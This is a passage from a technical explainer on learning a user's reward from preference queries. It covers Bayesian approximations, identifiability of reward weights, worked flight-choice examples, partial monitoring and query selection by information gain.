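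The test covered 12 sets of simulated data, including walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method received 60 further comparisons of short trajectories, answered by a simulated user who made mistakes roughly 5 to 15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik measured how well the learned models predicted answers to 3,000 other comparisons. Over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF predicted better than an ensemble of networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network) and the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian around the best-fitting network). Its lead over MCMC on the last layer was not conclusive (p = 0.064). PreferenceEKF took 12.1 minutes, compared with 354.6 for Laplace and 780.2 for last-layer MCMC.

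These scores show that the belief predicts answers well, but not that it is close to the true posterior, which nobody can compute for these networks. The belief is also Gaussian, so it cannot represent a posterior with several peaks. None of the methods did well at predicting crowd-sourced answers from real people, who may want different things. Choosing comparisons actively instead of at random gave PreferenceEKF only a slight and statistically uncertain advantage (p = 0.077), which is disappointing for a method designed to support that choice. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods, so the better predictions did not produce better behaviour.

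In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) checked their approximation against a reference posterior. Their method, QVIRL, learns from demonstrations and combines variational inference with the Q-value shortcut from ValueWalk. A network gives the mean and spread of each Q-value and the correlations between them, which together define a Gaussian. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The formula that turns Q-values into rewards contains a maximum. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance.

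The researchers generated 100 random 8-by-8 grid worlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. In worlds this small, ValueWalk can sample the posterior well enough to serve as the reference. The comparison also included AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only one estimate of each Q-value.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior (lower is better) | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
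| Log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| States whose true reward lies in the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Return of the resulting policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as wide as they should be, but AVRIL's are far too narrow. An AVRIL interval that should contain the true reward in nine states out of ten contains it in about five. A system with a posterior this narrow would stop asking questions too early. In a related test, the methods chose where to request the next demonstration. AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk.

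Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on the raw screen images of two Atari games. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong imitation method that does not produce a posterior. No reference posterior exists for tasks of that size, so the evidence that QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate comes from the small grids.

The Q-value shortcut matters less for proxy queries with stored behaviour. It would be more useful in a system that also learns from demonstrations, as Merker and colleagues' robot arm does before its first question. The Gaussian shape limits both methods. If a very careful user picks C over A, every red-eye penalty below 2 becomes nearly impossible, while the rest keep their relative odds. A Gaussian can move and narrow, but it cannot represent this sharp edge at 2.

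## What the answers can reveal about the reward

A system can compute its posterior exactly, ask unlimited questions and still not learn the reward. Suppose the proxy pool is fixed, the answer model describes the user correctly, and the user's mistakes are independent. As the user answers each permitted query more times, the share of answers going to each option approaches the probability in the answer model. These probabilities are all the system can learn from the pool, so it cannot distinguish two rewards that imply the same probabilities for every permitted query.

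### From answer frequencies to differences in value

For two options in the same query, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't contain the normalising sum, because it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

log [ P(wᵢ | r, Q) / P(wⱼ | r, Q) ] = β [ V_r(wᵢ) − V_r(wⱼ) ]

If the system knows β, it can find the difference in value between two behaviours by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their choice frequencies and dividing by β. The other options in the query don't affect this ratio, a property that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) calls Luce's choice axiom. With β = 1 and all three flights on offer, the flight buyer chooses B 54.6 times as often as A, and C 2.7 times as often as A. The logarithms of these ratios are 4 and 1, so B is worth 4 more than A, and C is worth 1 more. Adding a constant to all three values wouldn't change the frequencies, so they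 don't show that A itself is worth −14.

The system can work out the difference in value between behaviours A and C without comparing them directly, by asking about A and B, then about B and C, and adding the two differences. The queries form a graph in which each behaviour is a point and two points are connected whenever a query offers both. If the graph is connected, meaning that some path leads from each point to every other, the answers fix all the values up to one shared constant. For a pool of n different behaviours, the answers then give n − 1 independent differences in value.

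If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own constant. Suppose the only questions compare flight A with B and D with E, and the system has no information about how a flight's value depends on its features. Adding 10 to the values of both D and E then changes no answer, but it can change whether B or D is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which the choice is to keep or replace an engine and all comparisons are between actions at the same mileage. The reward reconstructed from the preferences is 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, yet it predicts every preference correctly. Reward models for language models have the same ambiguity when people only compare responses to the same prompt.

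### Order and strength

These differences come from the user's mistakes. A user who never makes mistakes reveals only which of two behaviours is better, so the answers rank the behaviours without showing how much better one is than another.

The contrast is clearest in the flight example when, as before, only the red-eye penalty p is unknown and may be 0 or 3. The table lists the three possible pairs. Its last column gives the average amount an answer adds to the log odds of p = 3 when the user's true penalty is 3.

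| Query | Chance of the second flight if p = 0 | Chance of the second flight if p = 3 | Choice of a user who never errs | Average gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 98.2% | 98.2% | B for every p | 0 |
| B or C | 0.2% | 4.7% | B if p is below 6 | 0.10 |
| A or C | 11.9% | 73.1% | C if p is above 2 | 1.01 |

A and B are both red-eyes, so the first query gives no information about p. In the second query, both kinds of user prefer B and differ only in how often they pick C by mistake, which is about once in 21 answers for a user with p = 3 and about once in 400 for a user with p = 0. In the third query, the two kinds of user prefer different options. If p is 3, it would take about 5 answers to the third query, on average, to raise the probability of p = 3 from 50% to 99%, and about 48 answers to the second.

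If p could be any number, the choices of a user who never errs would show only that it lies between 2 and 6. The choice frequencies of a user who sometimes errs would show more. When β = 1, the log odds of choosing C over A equal p − 2, so a user who chooses C 73.1% of the time has p = 3, and one who chooses it 88.1% of the time has p = 4. Estimating p this way takes many answers, since the standard error is still about 0.23 after 100 answers to the query about A and C.

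A short run of consistent answers doesn't show how strong a preference is. The user with p = 3 has a 21% chance of choosing C five times in a row, and after such a run the likelihood keeps rising as p grows. In general, as Fang and colleagues describe, the best-fitting value of an option that wins all its comparisons is infinite. A Bayesian system avoids this because its prior makes extreme penalties improbable, but the size of its estimate then depends on the prior rather than the answers.

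Exact choices divide the space of rewards into cells, and each boundary contains the weights for which two behaviours tie. If the price weight is −1 and the stop penalty s is unknown as well as p, the boundaries are the lines s = 1, p = 2 and p = 1 + s. The true reward lies in the cell where p is between 2 and 1 + s. The reward of a user who would pay $100 to avoid a stop and $50 to avoid a red-eye lies in the same cell, so an unerring user would answer every query the same way under either reward. With more weights, the boundaries are hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of lines.

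Noisy answers can therefore reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Unlimited noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectory determine the reward of every possible transition, whereas noiseless comparisons always leave at least the scale undetermined. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. This is a serious limitation, because the inferred strength of a preference is only as trustworthy as the assumed link between strength and error. For example, a user with p = 0 who simply clicks on the wrong flight 5% of the time would answer the query about B and C almost exactly like a user with p = 3.

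Gambles can also reveal how strong a user's preferences are, even if the user never errs. The flight buyer prefers C to a gamble between A and B until the chance of getting B reaches one in four, which shows that C lies a quarter of the way from A to B in value. Skalse and colleagues proved that a full set of such choices determines the total reward of each trajectory up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant.

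### When the weights are unknown

The analysis so far gives each behaviour a value of its own. A linear reward ties the values together, since the difference between two behaviours is w · (μᵢ − μⱼ). Two weight vectors w and w′ are then indistinguishable, for connected queries and a known β, exactly when

(w − w′) · (μᵢ − μ₁) = 0 for every behaviour i in the pool.

w and w′ can differ only in directions orthogonal to all the differences in feature expectations. With n behaviours, at most n − 1 of these differences are independent, so determining all d weights of a reward requires at least d + 1 behaviours. Proxies that lead to the same behaviour count once, so a hundred proxies that each lead to A, B or C give at most two independent differences.

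Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an exact condition for learning a linear reward from pairwise queries. It amounts to requiring that the differences between the options in each query together span the whole space of weights. Under this condition, connected queries are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because all options share the same weights. For example, asking about A against B and D against E gives the same two numbers as asking about A, B and C, although no query links the two pairs. More queries may also add nothing, as when A against C is followed by D against E, since both pairs differ by $2 and an overnight leg.

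The simplest hidden direction is a feature that never varies, such as lava in a training environment that has none. Mindermann and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. A finite list of rewards can also hide a shortage of behaviours, as it does in their experiments. Their flight task has 100 flights, so the answers can determine at most 99 numbers, fewer than the unknowns in a reward with hundreds of interaction terms. But the simulated user's reward came from a finite list of random draws, and two such draws almost never differ only along a hidden direction. Unlimited answers could therefore identify the right reward on the list, even where they could not determine the terms of an arbitrary reward.

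### Rewards that favour expensive flights

The flight pool has a hidden direction even though all three features vary. With three unknown weights, A, B and C supply one number too few. The two differences are

μ_B − μ_A = (1, −1, 0) and μ_C − μ_A = (2, 0, −1)

and the direction (1, 1, 2) is at right angles to both. The reason is a coincidence in the flights on sale. Price plus stops plus twice the red-eye feature comes to 9 for each of them. Adding t times (1, 1, 2) to the weights therefore adds 9t to the value of every flight, and the constant cancels.

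| Weights (price, stops, red-eye) | A | B | C | B − A | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −6, −5) | −23 | −19 | −22 | 4 | 1 |
| (−1, −5, −3) | −14 | −10 | −13 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, −3, 1) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The middle row is the true reward. A user with the weights in the last row likes to pay more and enjoys flying overnight, but would answer every query about these flights with the same probabilities as a user with the true reward. This user picks B over A because B has no stop and costs more, and C over A because the extra $2 outweighs losing the night flight.

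Some later decisions are still safe. E differs from D exactly as C differs from A, so E is worth 1 more than D under all three rewards. But the assistant could get the choice between B and D wrong. D is the same flight as B for a dollar less, yet under the last reward the assistant would choose B and pay the extra dollar. The theory of optimal policies addresses which decisions are unaffected by this kind of ambiguity.

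### The scale

If the system doesn't know β either, it also can't learn the overall scale of the weights. The answers depend only on β times the weights, so a user with twice the weights and half the β gives the same answers. Li and Xu therefore treat the noise level as fixed instead of estimating it. Not knowing the scale is often harmless, because doubling all the weights never changes which flight is best.

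It matters more when the system has already fixed one of the weights. Suppose the price weight is −1, so the penalties are in dollars. Three settings then fit the answers about A, B and C equally well: β = 1 with s = 5 and p = 3; β = 2 with s = 3 and p = 2.5; and β = 0.5 with s = 9 and p = 4. The red-eye penalty is above 2 in all three, so the assistant buys E rather than D in each case, but how much more it would be worth paying for E than for D depends on which setting is correct.

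### The posterior in the limit

Each answer multiplies the odds between two rewards by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under them. For indistinguishable rewards that ratio is always 1, so their odds stay the same as in the prior however many answers arrive. When a query distinguishes a wrong reward from the true one, each answer to it raises the log odds in favour of the true reward on average, as the last column of the table of pairs shows. If the system keeps asking such queries, the probability of the wrong reward falls towards zero. The posterior therefore concentrates on the rewards indistinguishable from the true one, in the same proportions as the prior. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for demonstrations: the posterior contracts to the set of rewards that lead to the same behaviour as the true one.

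Statisticians call this situation partial identification. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, describes the limiting distribution as the prior restricted to the region that the data allow. That region is a whole cell when choices are noiseless, and the line of weights (−1, −5, −3) + t(1, 1, 2) when choices about A, B and C are noisy and β is known.

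The answers can change the system's beliefs even about things the queries can't reveal. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, point out that data can change the belief about an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to an identified one. Suppose the prior for the three flight weights is uniform between −9 and 9, the range that Mindermann and colleagues used. Before any questions, there is a 50% chance that the user prefers cheaper flights. After unlimited answers, the posterior is uniform along the part of the line that stays within the range, where t runs from −3 to 6. The price weight is negative only when t is below 1, so the chance that the user prefers cheaper flights has fallen to 4/9, or 44%.

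No answer favoured (1, −3, 1) over (−1, −5, −3), and the odds between those two are still even. The shift comes from the limits of the range, which extends further on one side of the true reward than on the other. An assistant that plans with the average reward on the line, (0.5, −3.5, 0), correctly buys E rather than D, but it also pays $7 for B when the identical D costs $6. More answers from the same pool would only make the assistant more certain of these averages.

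### What can rule out the remaining rewards

The easiest remedy is to use the prior. Almost nobody prefers to pay more for the same flight, and a prior that allows only negative price weights removes (1, −3, 1) and every other reward with t of 1 or more. The remaining rewards still imply different trade-offs. With the weights (−2, −6, −5), the user would pay up to $2.50 to avoid a red-eye, and with (−0.5, −4.5, −2), which is also on the line, up to $4. Fixing the price weight at −1 leaves a single reward, which is why the assistant could in principle learn both penalties from these flights. When β is known, though, fixing the price weight does more than set the units. With β = 1, this assumes that the user picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights 73% of the time when their prices differ by $1.

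Li and Xu show that one can always make the weights unique by setting their component in the hidden directions to zero, which leaves all the answer probabilities unchanged, but this convenient default can do harm. For the flights, it selects (1, −3, 1), the shortest weight vector on the line. Its squared entries add up to 11, compared with 35 for the true weights. For the same reason, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, another common default, would make the lover of expensive night flights more probable than the actual user. The rule does pick one reward from a set that the data can't narrow down, as intended, but it doesn't take into account that people dislike paying.

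Adding another behaviour to the pool can supply the missing information. If the assistant could also offer D, a query about B and D would isolate the effect of price. The true user picks D 73% of the time, and a user with weights (1, −3, 1) picks it 27% of the time. For D, price plus stops plus twice the red-eye feature is 8 instead of 9, so adding this one flight makes all three weights identifiable. E would also work. A $5 red-eye with two stops would not, because its total is again 9, even though it looks less like the original flights than D does. New proxies that select A, B or C would not help either, and neither would policies that choose among them at random. In a large environment, a bigger pool may contain the behaviour that random draws missed. If only three flights are on sale, there are no others to add, and the system would have to ask about a different environment.

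The system could also ask how strongly the user prefers one flight to another. This helps with two of the gaps. It gives distances where an unerring user's choices would reveal only an order, and it can recover the scale when β is unknown. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when the scale can be recovered for a method that trains language models on graded preferences. In their model, a preference has to exceed a known margin, measured in units of reward. For the flights, the system could ask whether C is better than A at all, and whether it is better by at least 1. With the true weights and β = 1, the user says yes 73% of the time to the first question and 50% to the second. With half the weights and β = 2, the figures would be 73% and 27%, so the second question distinguishes the two cases.

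A single comparison is not enough for this, nor are margins that could equally well be differences between fixed scores for the options. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that the strength labels people give, such as "slightly better", don't provide the quantities their theorem requires. Someone has to decide how many units of reward "slightly" represents.

Stated strengths of preference don't help determine t, the position along (1, 1, 2). If a user says that B beats A by 4 and C beats A by 1, every reward on the line still fits, because strengths are differences too. One reliable absolute rating of one flight would determine t, because a flight's total reward changes along the line. A, for example, is worth −14 with the true weights and 4 with (1, −3, 1). In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, the exact total rewards of trajectories likewise determine a constant that comparisons between complete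 trajectories do not. A rating only works if the user and the system agree on what zero means. If the reward also includes an unknown value for making the trip at all, that value can offset the 9t, and the ratings of A, B and C again fit every reward on the line.

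## When the answers are enough to find the best policy

The flight assistant can choose correctly between D and E without knowing where the user's reward lies on the line (−1, −5, −3) + t(1, 1, 2), because E is worth 1 more than D under every reward on it. In general, the system loses nothing by not identifying the true reward if some policy is optimal under every reward that the answers can't distinguish from the true one, because it can follow that policy.

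The assistant still has to pick the shared policy. Suppose it knows every weight except the red-eye penalty p, and a user who never errs prefers C to A. Any p of 2 or more fits this answer, and E is at least as good as D for all of these values, with a tie at exactly p = 2. An assistant that settled on p = 2 and broke the tie at random could buy D, whereas one that looked for a flight optimal under every remaining p would buy E.

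### Matching the data to its use

Skalse and colleagues built a general framework on this idea. They describe a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward and returns the data that a user with that reward would produce if asked without limit. A second function, g, takes a reward and returns whatever the system needs, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for the use if, for any two rewards R and R′,

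f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′).

Each function groups together the rewards for which it gives the same output. The data suffice when every group of f fits inside a single group of g. Otherwise, further processing does not help, because anything computed from f alone is at least as ambiguous as f. For example, reducing choice frequencies to a ranking can lose information about the reward but cannot add any.

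For optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues worked out the groups exactly. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the value function of the new reward, meaning the best total that a policy can collect from each state onwards. The actions that were optimal before must reach this value, and all others must fall short of it. In the flight choice no later reward matters, so the condition is simply that the same flight scores highest. A reward that gives E a score of 100 and D a score of −50 is as good as the true one for choosing between them.

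All this assumes that the user has a single reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user answer that two options are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer, and models such a user with several rewards. In general, no single policy is best for all of these rewards, so the system can at most look for the policies that no other policy beats on every objective.

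### Why exact rankings can fall short

If a user compares every pair of complete trajectories and makes mistakes according to the answer model, the answers are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that only two kinds of ambiguity remain. Rewards for transitions that the machine can never reach stay unknown, which is harmless as long as it never reaches them. The answers also can't rule out potential shaping, which turns a reward R into

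R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The theorem allows only those Φ that have the same value k in every possible starting state. Every trajectory's total therefore changes by −k, and the best policy stays the best.

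Even if the user never errs, comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy. They rank the trajectories, which is enough when the machine can choose a trajectory directly. In a random environment, it can only choose among lotteries over trajectories, and which lottery is best depends on how much the trajectories differ in reward, which a ranking doesn't show.

Suppose an airline sells a standby ticket that gives the passenger A or B with equal probability. For the flight buyer, who has p = 3, the ticket is worth −12 on average and C is worth −13, so standby is better. For a second user who differs only in having p = 5, A, B and C are worth −16, −12 and −13, so standby is worth −14 on average and C is better. Both users rank the flights B, C, A, so if neither errs, they answer every question about those three flights identically. If they err with β = 1, their answers distinguish them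 over repeated questions, because the first chooses C over A 73% of the time and the second 95%.

A user who never errs can still give enough information to find the best policy when comparing lotteries. These comparisons don't determine the reward function's scale or additive constant, but neither affects which policy is best. In a random environment, each proxy produces a lottery over trajectories, so a user who answers proxy queries by judging average results is comparing lotteries, though only the few produced by the proxies in the pool.

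The restricted set of questions is the main obstacle to applying these theorems here. The theorems assume that the user compares every trajectory or every lottery, as many times as necessary, but a pool of A, B and C leaves out nearly all of those comparisons. The theorems also keep the environment fixed, and Skalse and colleagues have a separate, more pessimistic result for when the environment changes.

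### What a restricted pool has to measure

Linear rewards make up for some of the missing comparisons, because a feature is worth the same in every flight. Suppose the difference in feature expectations between two candidate policies π and π′ is a weighted sum of differences that the queries measure:

μ(π) − μ(π′) = c₁(μ₁ − μ₁′) + c₂(μ₂ − μ₂′) + …

Here each pair, such as μ₁ and μ₁′, belongs to two options in the same query. Multiplying both sides by the weights w turns each difference in features into a difference in value. Noisy answers reveal the differences on the right, so they also reveal the one on the left, even if the user has never seen π or π′. An unknown β changes the scale of these differences but not the order of the policies.

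In linear algebra terms, the difference between the two candidates must lie in the span of the measured differences. If this holds for every pair of candidates, all reward functions that the answers can't distinguish rank the candidates in the same order, so the same candidate is best under all of them.

For the pool of A, B and C, a difference lies in the span exactly when its price entry, its stops entry and twice its red-eye entry add up to zero. The table applies this test to three later choices, one of which involves a new flight F, a nonstop red-eye at $9.

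| Later choice | Difference (price, stops, red-eye) | Sum | Built from the pool as |
|---|---|---|---|
| E rather than D | (2, 0, −1) | 0 | C − A |
| C rather than standby | (1.5, 0.5, −1) | 0 | (C − A) − ½(B − A) |
| F rather than B | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | not possible |

Since E − D equals C − A, one reliable answer to the query about A and C is enough to choose between D and E. The assistant doesn't need to know whether p is 3 or 30, or what the other weights are. With β = 1, a single answer identifies the right flight only 73% of the time, but the majority of 11 answers identifies it 95% of the time.

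B and F are both nonstop red-eyes, and F costs $2 more. No number of answers about A, B and C can confirm that the user prefers B to F, though that is the natural guess. B's value minus F's is 2 − 2t, which is positive when t is below 1 and negative when t is above 1.

If the weights can take any values, the span condition is necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, some hidden direction changes the value of one candidate relative to another. Moving the weights far enough in opposite ways along that direction makes different candidates the best, so no policy is optimal under all the indistinguishable rewards.

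The condition is stricter when the user never errs, because exact answers give only the sign of each difference. These answers settle a new choice only if the system can write that choice's difference as a sum of the answered differences, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. The query about A and C meets this condition for the choice between D and E. If the assistant may ask only about A against B and B against C, the unerring user picks B both times, which leaves open whether C beats A. A noisy user's choice frequencies would settle it, because they also show how much better B is than each of the others. The comparison between standby and C also needs a negative multiplier, which is why the ranking could not settle it.

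### The same condition in partial monitoring

Researchers who study repeated decisions reached the span condition while working on a different problem, called partial monitoring. In partial monitoring, a learner acts in rounds and receives feedback that may not include the reward of its action. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that answers each prompt with either a cheap language model or an expensive one. The service can find out whether the cheap model's response was right only by paying for the expensive model as well.

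*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) studies problems where rewards and feedback are both linear in the same unknown weights. It calls a problem globally observable if the difference in features between any two actions lies in the span of what the learner can observe. A problem has a stronger property, local observability, if the learner can estimate the differences between plausibly optimal actions by taking only such actions.

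With finitely many actions, these properties determine how fast the smallest guaranteed regret grows over n rounds, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Kind of problem | Condition | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best under every possible reward | None |
| Easy | Locally observable | √n |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n |

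In a hard problem, the learner sometimes has to take an action it knows to be poor to gain information. If the assistant could learn only by buying A and C for the user, each purchase would be worth 5 or 6 less to the user than E. A query takes only the time needed to answer it, so for reward queries the important distinction is between hopeless problems and the rest. In a hopeless problem, the average loss per round need not shrink, however long the learner continues. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) proves the same lower bound for rewards that an adversary may change from round to round.

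Restricting the possible rewards can move a problem from one end of this table to the other. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) refines the span condition to cover only the directions in which two possible rewards can differ. If the assistant knows that the price weight is −1, the $2 price difference between B and F changes the user's reward by exactly 2, so the assistant doesn't need to observe anything to compare them. An assistant that buys B or F every week, and can ask only about A, B and C, faces a hopeless problem if the user might enjoy paying more. The weaker assumption that the price weight isn't positive is enough to make this problem trivial, because B is then never worse than F.

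### How many questions it takes

A difference can lie in the span and still take an impractical number of answers to measure. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe a problem in which each observation is mostly an average over all actions, and only a fraction ε depends on the chosen action. Any ε above zero satisfies the span condition. But to compare two actions, the learner has to divide the difference between their observations by ε, which also magnifies the noise. To reach the same accuracy, it needs 100 times as many measurements with ε = 0.1 as with ε = 1.

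Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, worked out what determines this number in general. In a bandit problem, a learner finds the best of several options by trying them, and "transductive" here means that the learner tries one set of options to choose from another. In one of their examples, a bartender wants to recommend an expensive whiskey but offers only cheap ones for tasting. The learner can measure the items in a set X and must choose from the items in a set Z. Lindner and colleagues showed that reward learning fits this description when the system has a fixed list of candidate policies. X is then the set of queries and Z the set of policies, each described by how often it visits each state. They treat the answer to a comparison as the difference in value plus random noise.

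Suppose the learner spends a fraction λₓ of its measurements on each x in X. The variance of its estimate of the value difference y · w, multiplied by the number of measurements, is

v(y, λ) = yᵀ ( Σ λₓ x xᵀ )⁻¹ y

if each measurement has noise of variance 1. Let z* be the best item and δ the permitted probability of choosing wrongly. Fiez and colleagues proved that the average number of measurements is at least

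log(1/2.4δ) × min over λ, max over z ≠ z*, of v(z* − z, λ) / [(z* − z) · w]²

The number of answers needed grows with the variance and is inversely proportional to the square of the gap in value, so halving the gap quadruples the number. The rival policy that is hardest to rule out determines the total. Greater confidence takes comparatively few extra answers, since the number depends only logarithmically on δ.

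The learner can't compute the best λ in advance, because the formula contains the unknown weights. Fiez and colleagues' algorithm, RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), works in rounds instead:

1. List the items that could still be best, starting with all of Z.
2. Choose the λ that minimises the largest variance v(z − z′, λ) over all pairs of items on the list.
3. Take enough measurements in these proportions to estimate every difference to within a target error.
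4. Estimate the weights by least squares and remove every item that another clearly beats.
5. Halve the target error and repeat until one item remains.

RAGE finds the best item with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of measurements it needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the vectors in X span the whole space. An allocation fixed in advance can need more measurements by a factor as large as the number of dimensions.

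The rule in step 2 often favours measuring poor items. In a standard test problem, the best item and its closest rival point in directions only 0.01 radians apart. The most useful item to measure is a third one, whose value is zero, because it lines up with the difference between the other two. The flight assistant's query about A and C works the same way, since neither flight is as good as B or E.

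Under RAGE's rule, every question would compare A with C to decide between D and E. The alternative is to compare A with B and B with C, then combine the two estimated differences. If all measurements were equally noisy, this would take four times as many questions, and a chain of k comparisons would take k² times as many as a direct comparison.

Real answers to a choice between two options vary in how much they reveal about the difference in value. Under the answer model, this information is proportional to the product of the two options' probabilities, which is largest when the options are close in value. The user picks B over A 98% of the time, so it takes many answers to tell a difference of 4 from a difference of 5. With β = 1, the route through B needs about 29 times as many answers as the direct question, even with the best split between the two pairs. *Improved Confidence Bounds for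 the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) adapts RAGE to yes-or-no answers of this kind. Since the best allocation now depends on the unknown reward, the algorithm gets a rough estimate in a burn-in phase, then plans each round using the previous round's estimate.

### When the pool is not enough

Skalse and colleagues' condition either holds or fails. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that it is hard to check except in simple cases, and that knowing it fails doesn't tell us whether the possible loss is large or trivial. Most existing methods don't tell us this either, because they pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and plan as if it were the true one.

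Lazzati and Metelli start from the feasible set, which contains every reward compatible with the feedback. For each use they define a loss L(r, x), the harm done by the output x if r is the true reward. When the output is a policy, the loss is its regret. They then choose the x with the smallest worst case:

min over x, max over feasible r, of L(r, x)

They call the resulting number the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. When the use is choosing a policy, an uninformativeness of zero means that some policy is optimal under every feasible reward, which is the condition this section began with.

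After unlimited noisy answers about A, B and C, with β known and every weight between −9 and 9, the feasible rewards are those with t between −3 and 6. The value of B minus that of F therefore ranges from 8 to −10. Choosing B risks a regret of 10 and choosing F a regret of 8, so the cautious assistant buys F, and the user pays $2 extra for nothing. The assistant can lower its worst-case average regret to about 4.4 by randomising, buying B with probability 4/9 and F otherwise.

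The worst case is therefore sensible only if the rewards that the system allows are sensible. If the assistant excludes positive price weights, t can't exceed 1, and B is better than F by between 0 and 8. B is then the safe choice, with a worst-case regret of zero. The best single estimate of the difference is 4, which could be wrong by up to 4. The same answers are therefore enough to choose a flight but not to measure how strong the preference is.

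Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more one policy is worth than another. It accepts demonstrations that are close to optimal, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies, all from people whose stated preferences contain no mistakes. An error-free answer to a proxy query is a comparison of policies, so the algorithm could use it. Rob-ReL searches the feasible set for the largest and smallest possible differences in worth, M and m. It returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as its estimate and half the range, (M − m)/2, as the uninformativeness.

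With high probability, the error exceeds the true uninformativeness by at most a chosen ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of the true value. The data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and 1/ε. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin. The smaller the margin, the more data the algorithm needs.

In the paper's one experiment, a simulated person named Alice values three kinds of object on a road with three lanes. The learner must use six pieces of feedback to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true value is 0.39. Rob-ReL calculated that the feedback allowed any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up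 to 1.64. The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment also used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it did not test how well the method works with limited data.

As presented, Rob-ReL compares two given policies and does not search for the best one. It also assumes faultless preferences, which is a poor fit for a user who picks A over C 27% of the time, since a single wrong answer can exclude the true reward from the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they have no probabilities for the feasible rewards. A Bayesian system has them, but with the uniform prior the average reward still favours higher prices, so the Bayesian assistant buys F as well. Adding D to the pool would let either assistant learn that B is the right choice.

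## Choosing the question that tells most about the reward

The answer model gives the probability of every possible answer before the user responds. The flight assistant can therefore calculate each question's expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an answer is predicted to reduce uncertainty about the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues used this measure to choose their queries.

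### Information gain in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a set of possibilities with probabilities P is

H = −Σ P log₂ P

in units called bits. Two equally probable rewards have an entropy of 1 bit, a million have about 20 bits, and certainty has none. The expected information gain of a query Q is

I(Q) = H[w | Q] − E_r H[w | Q, r]

The first term is the entropy of the answer w under the system's current belief. Even if the system knew the true reward r, it could not predict the answer perfectly, because users make mistakes. H[w | Q, r] is the entropy that would remain, and the second term uses E_r to average it over the rewards in the current belief. The difference between the two terms is the part of the uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing the reward.

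The table shows the formula's results for the flight assistant, which again treats red-eye penalties of p = 0 and p = 3 as equally likely and assumes β = 1. In the last row, a second airline sells a flight identical to A.

| Query | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy if p were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.984 | 0.683 | 0.300 |
| B or C | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
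| A, B or C | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.018 |
| A or B | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |
| A or its copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

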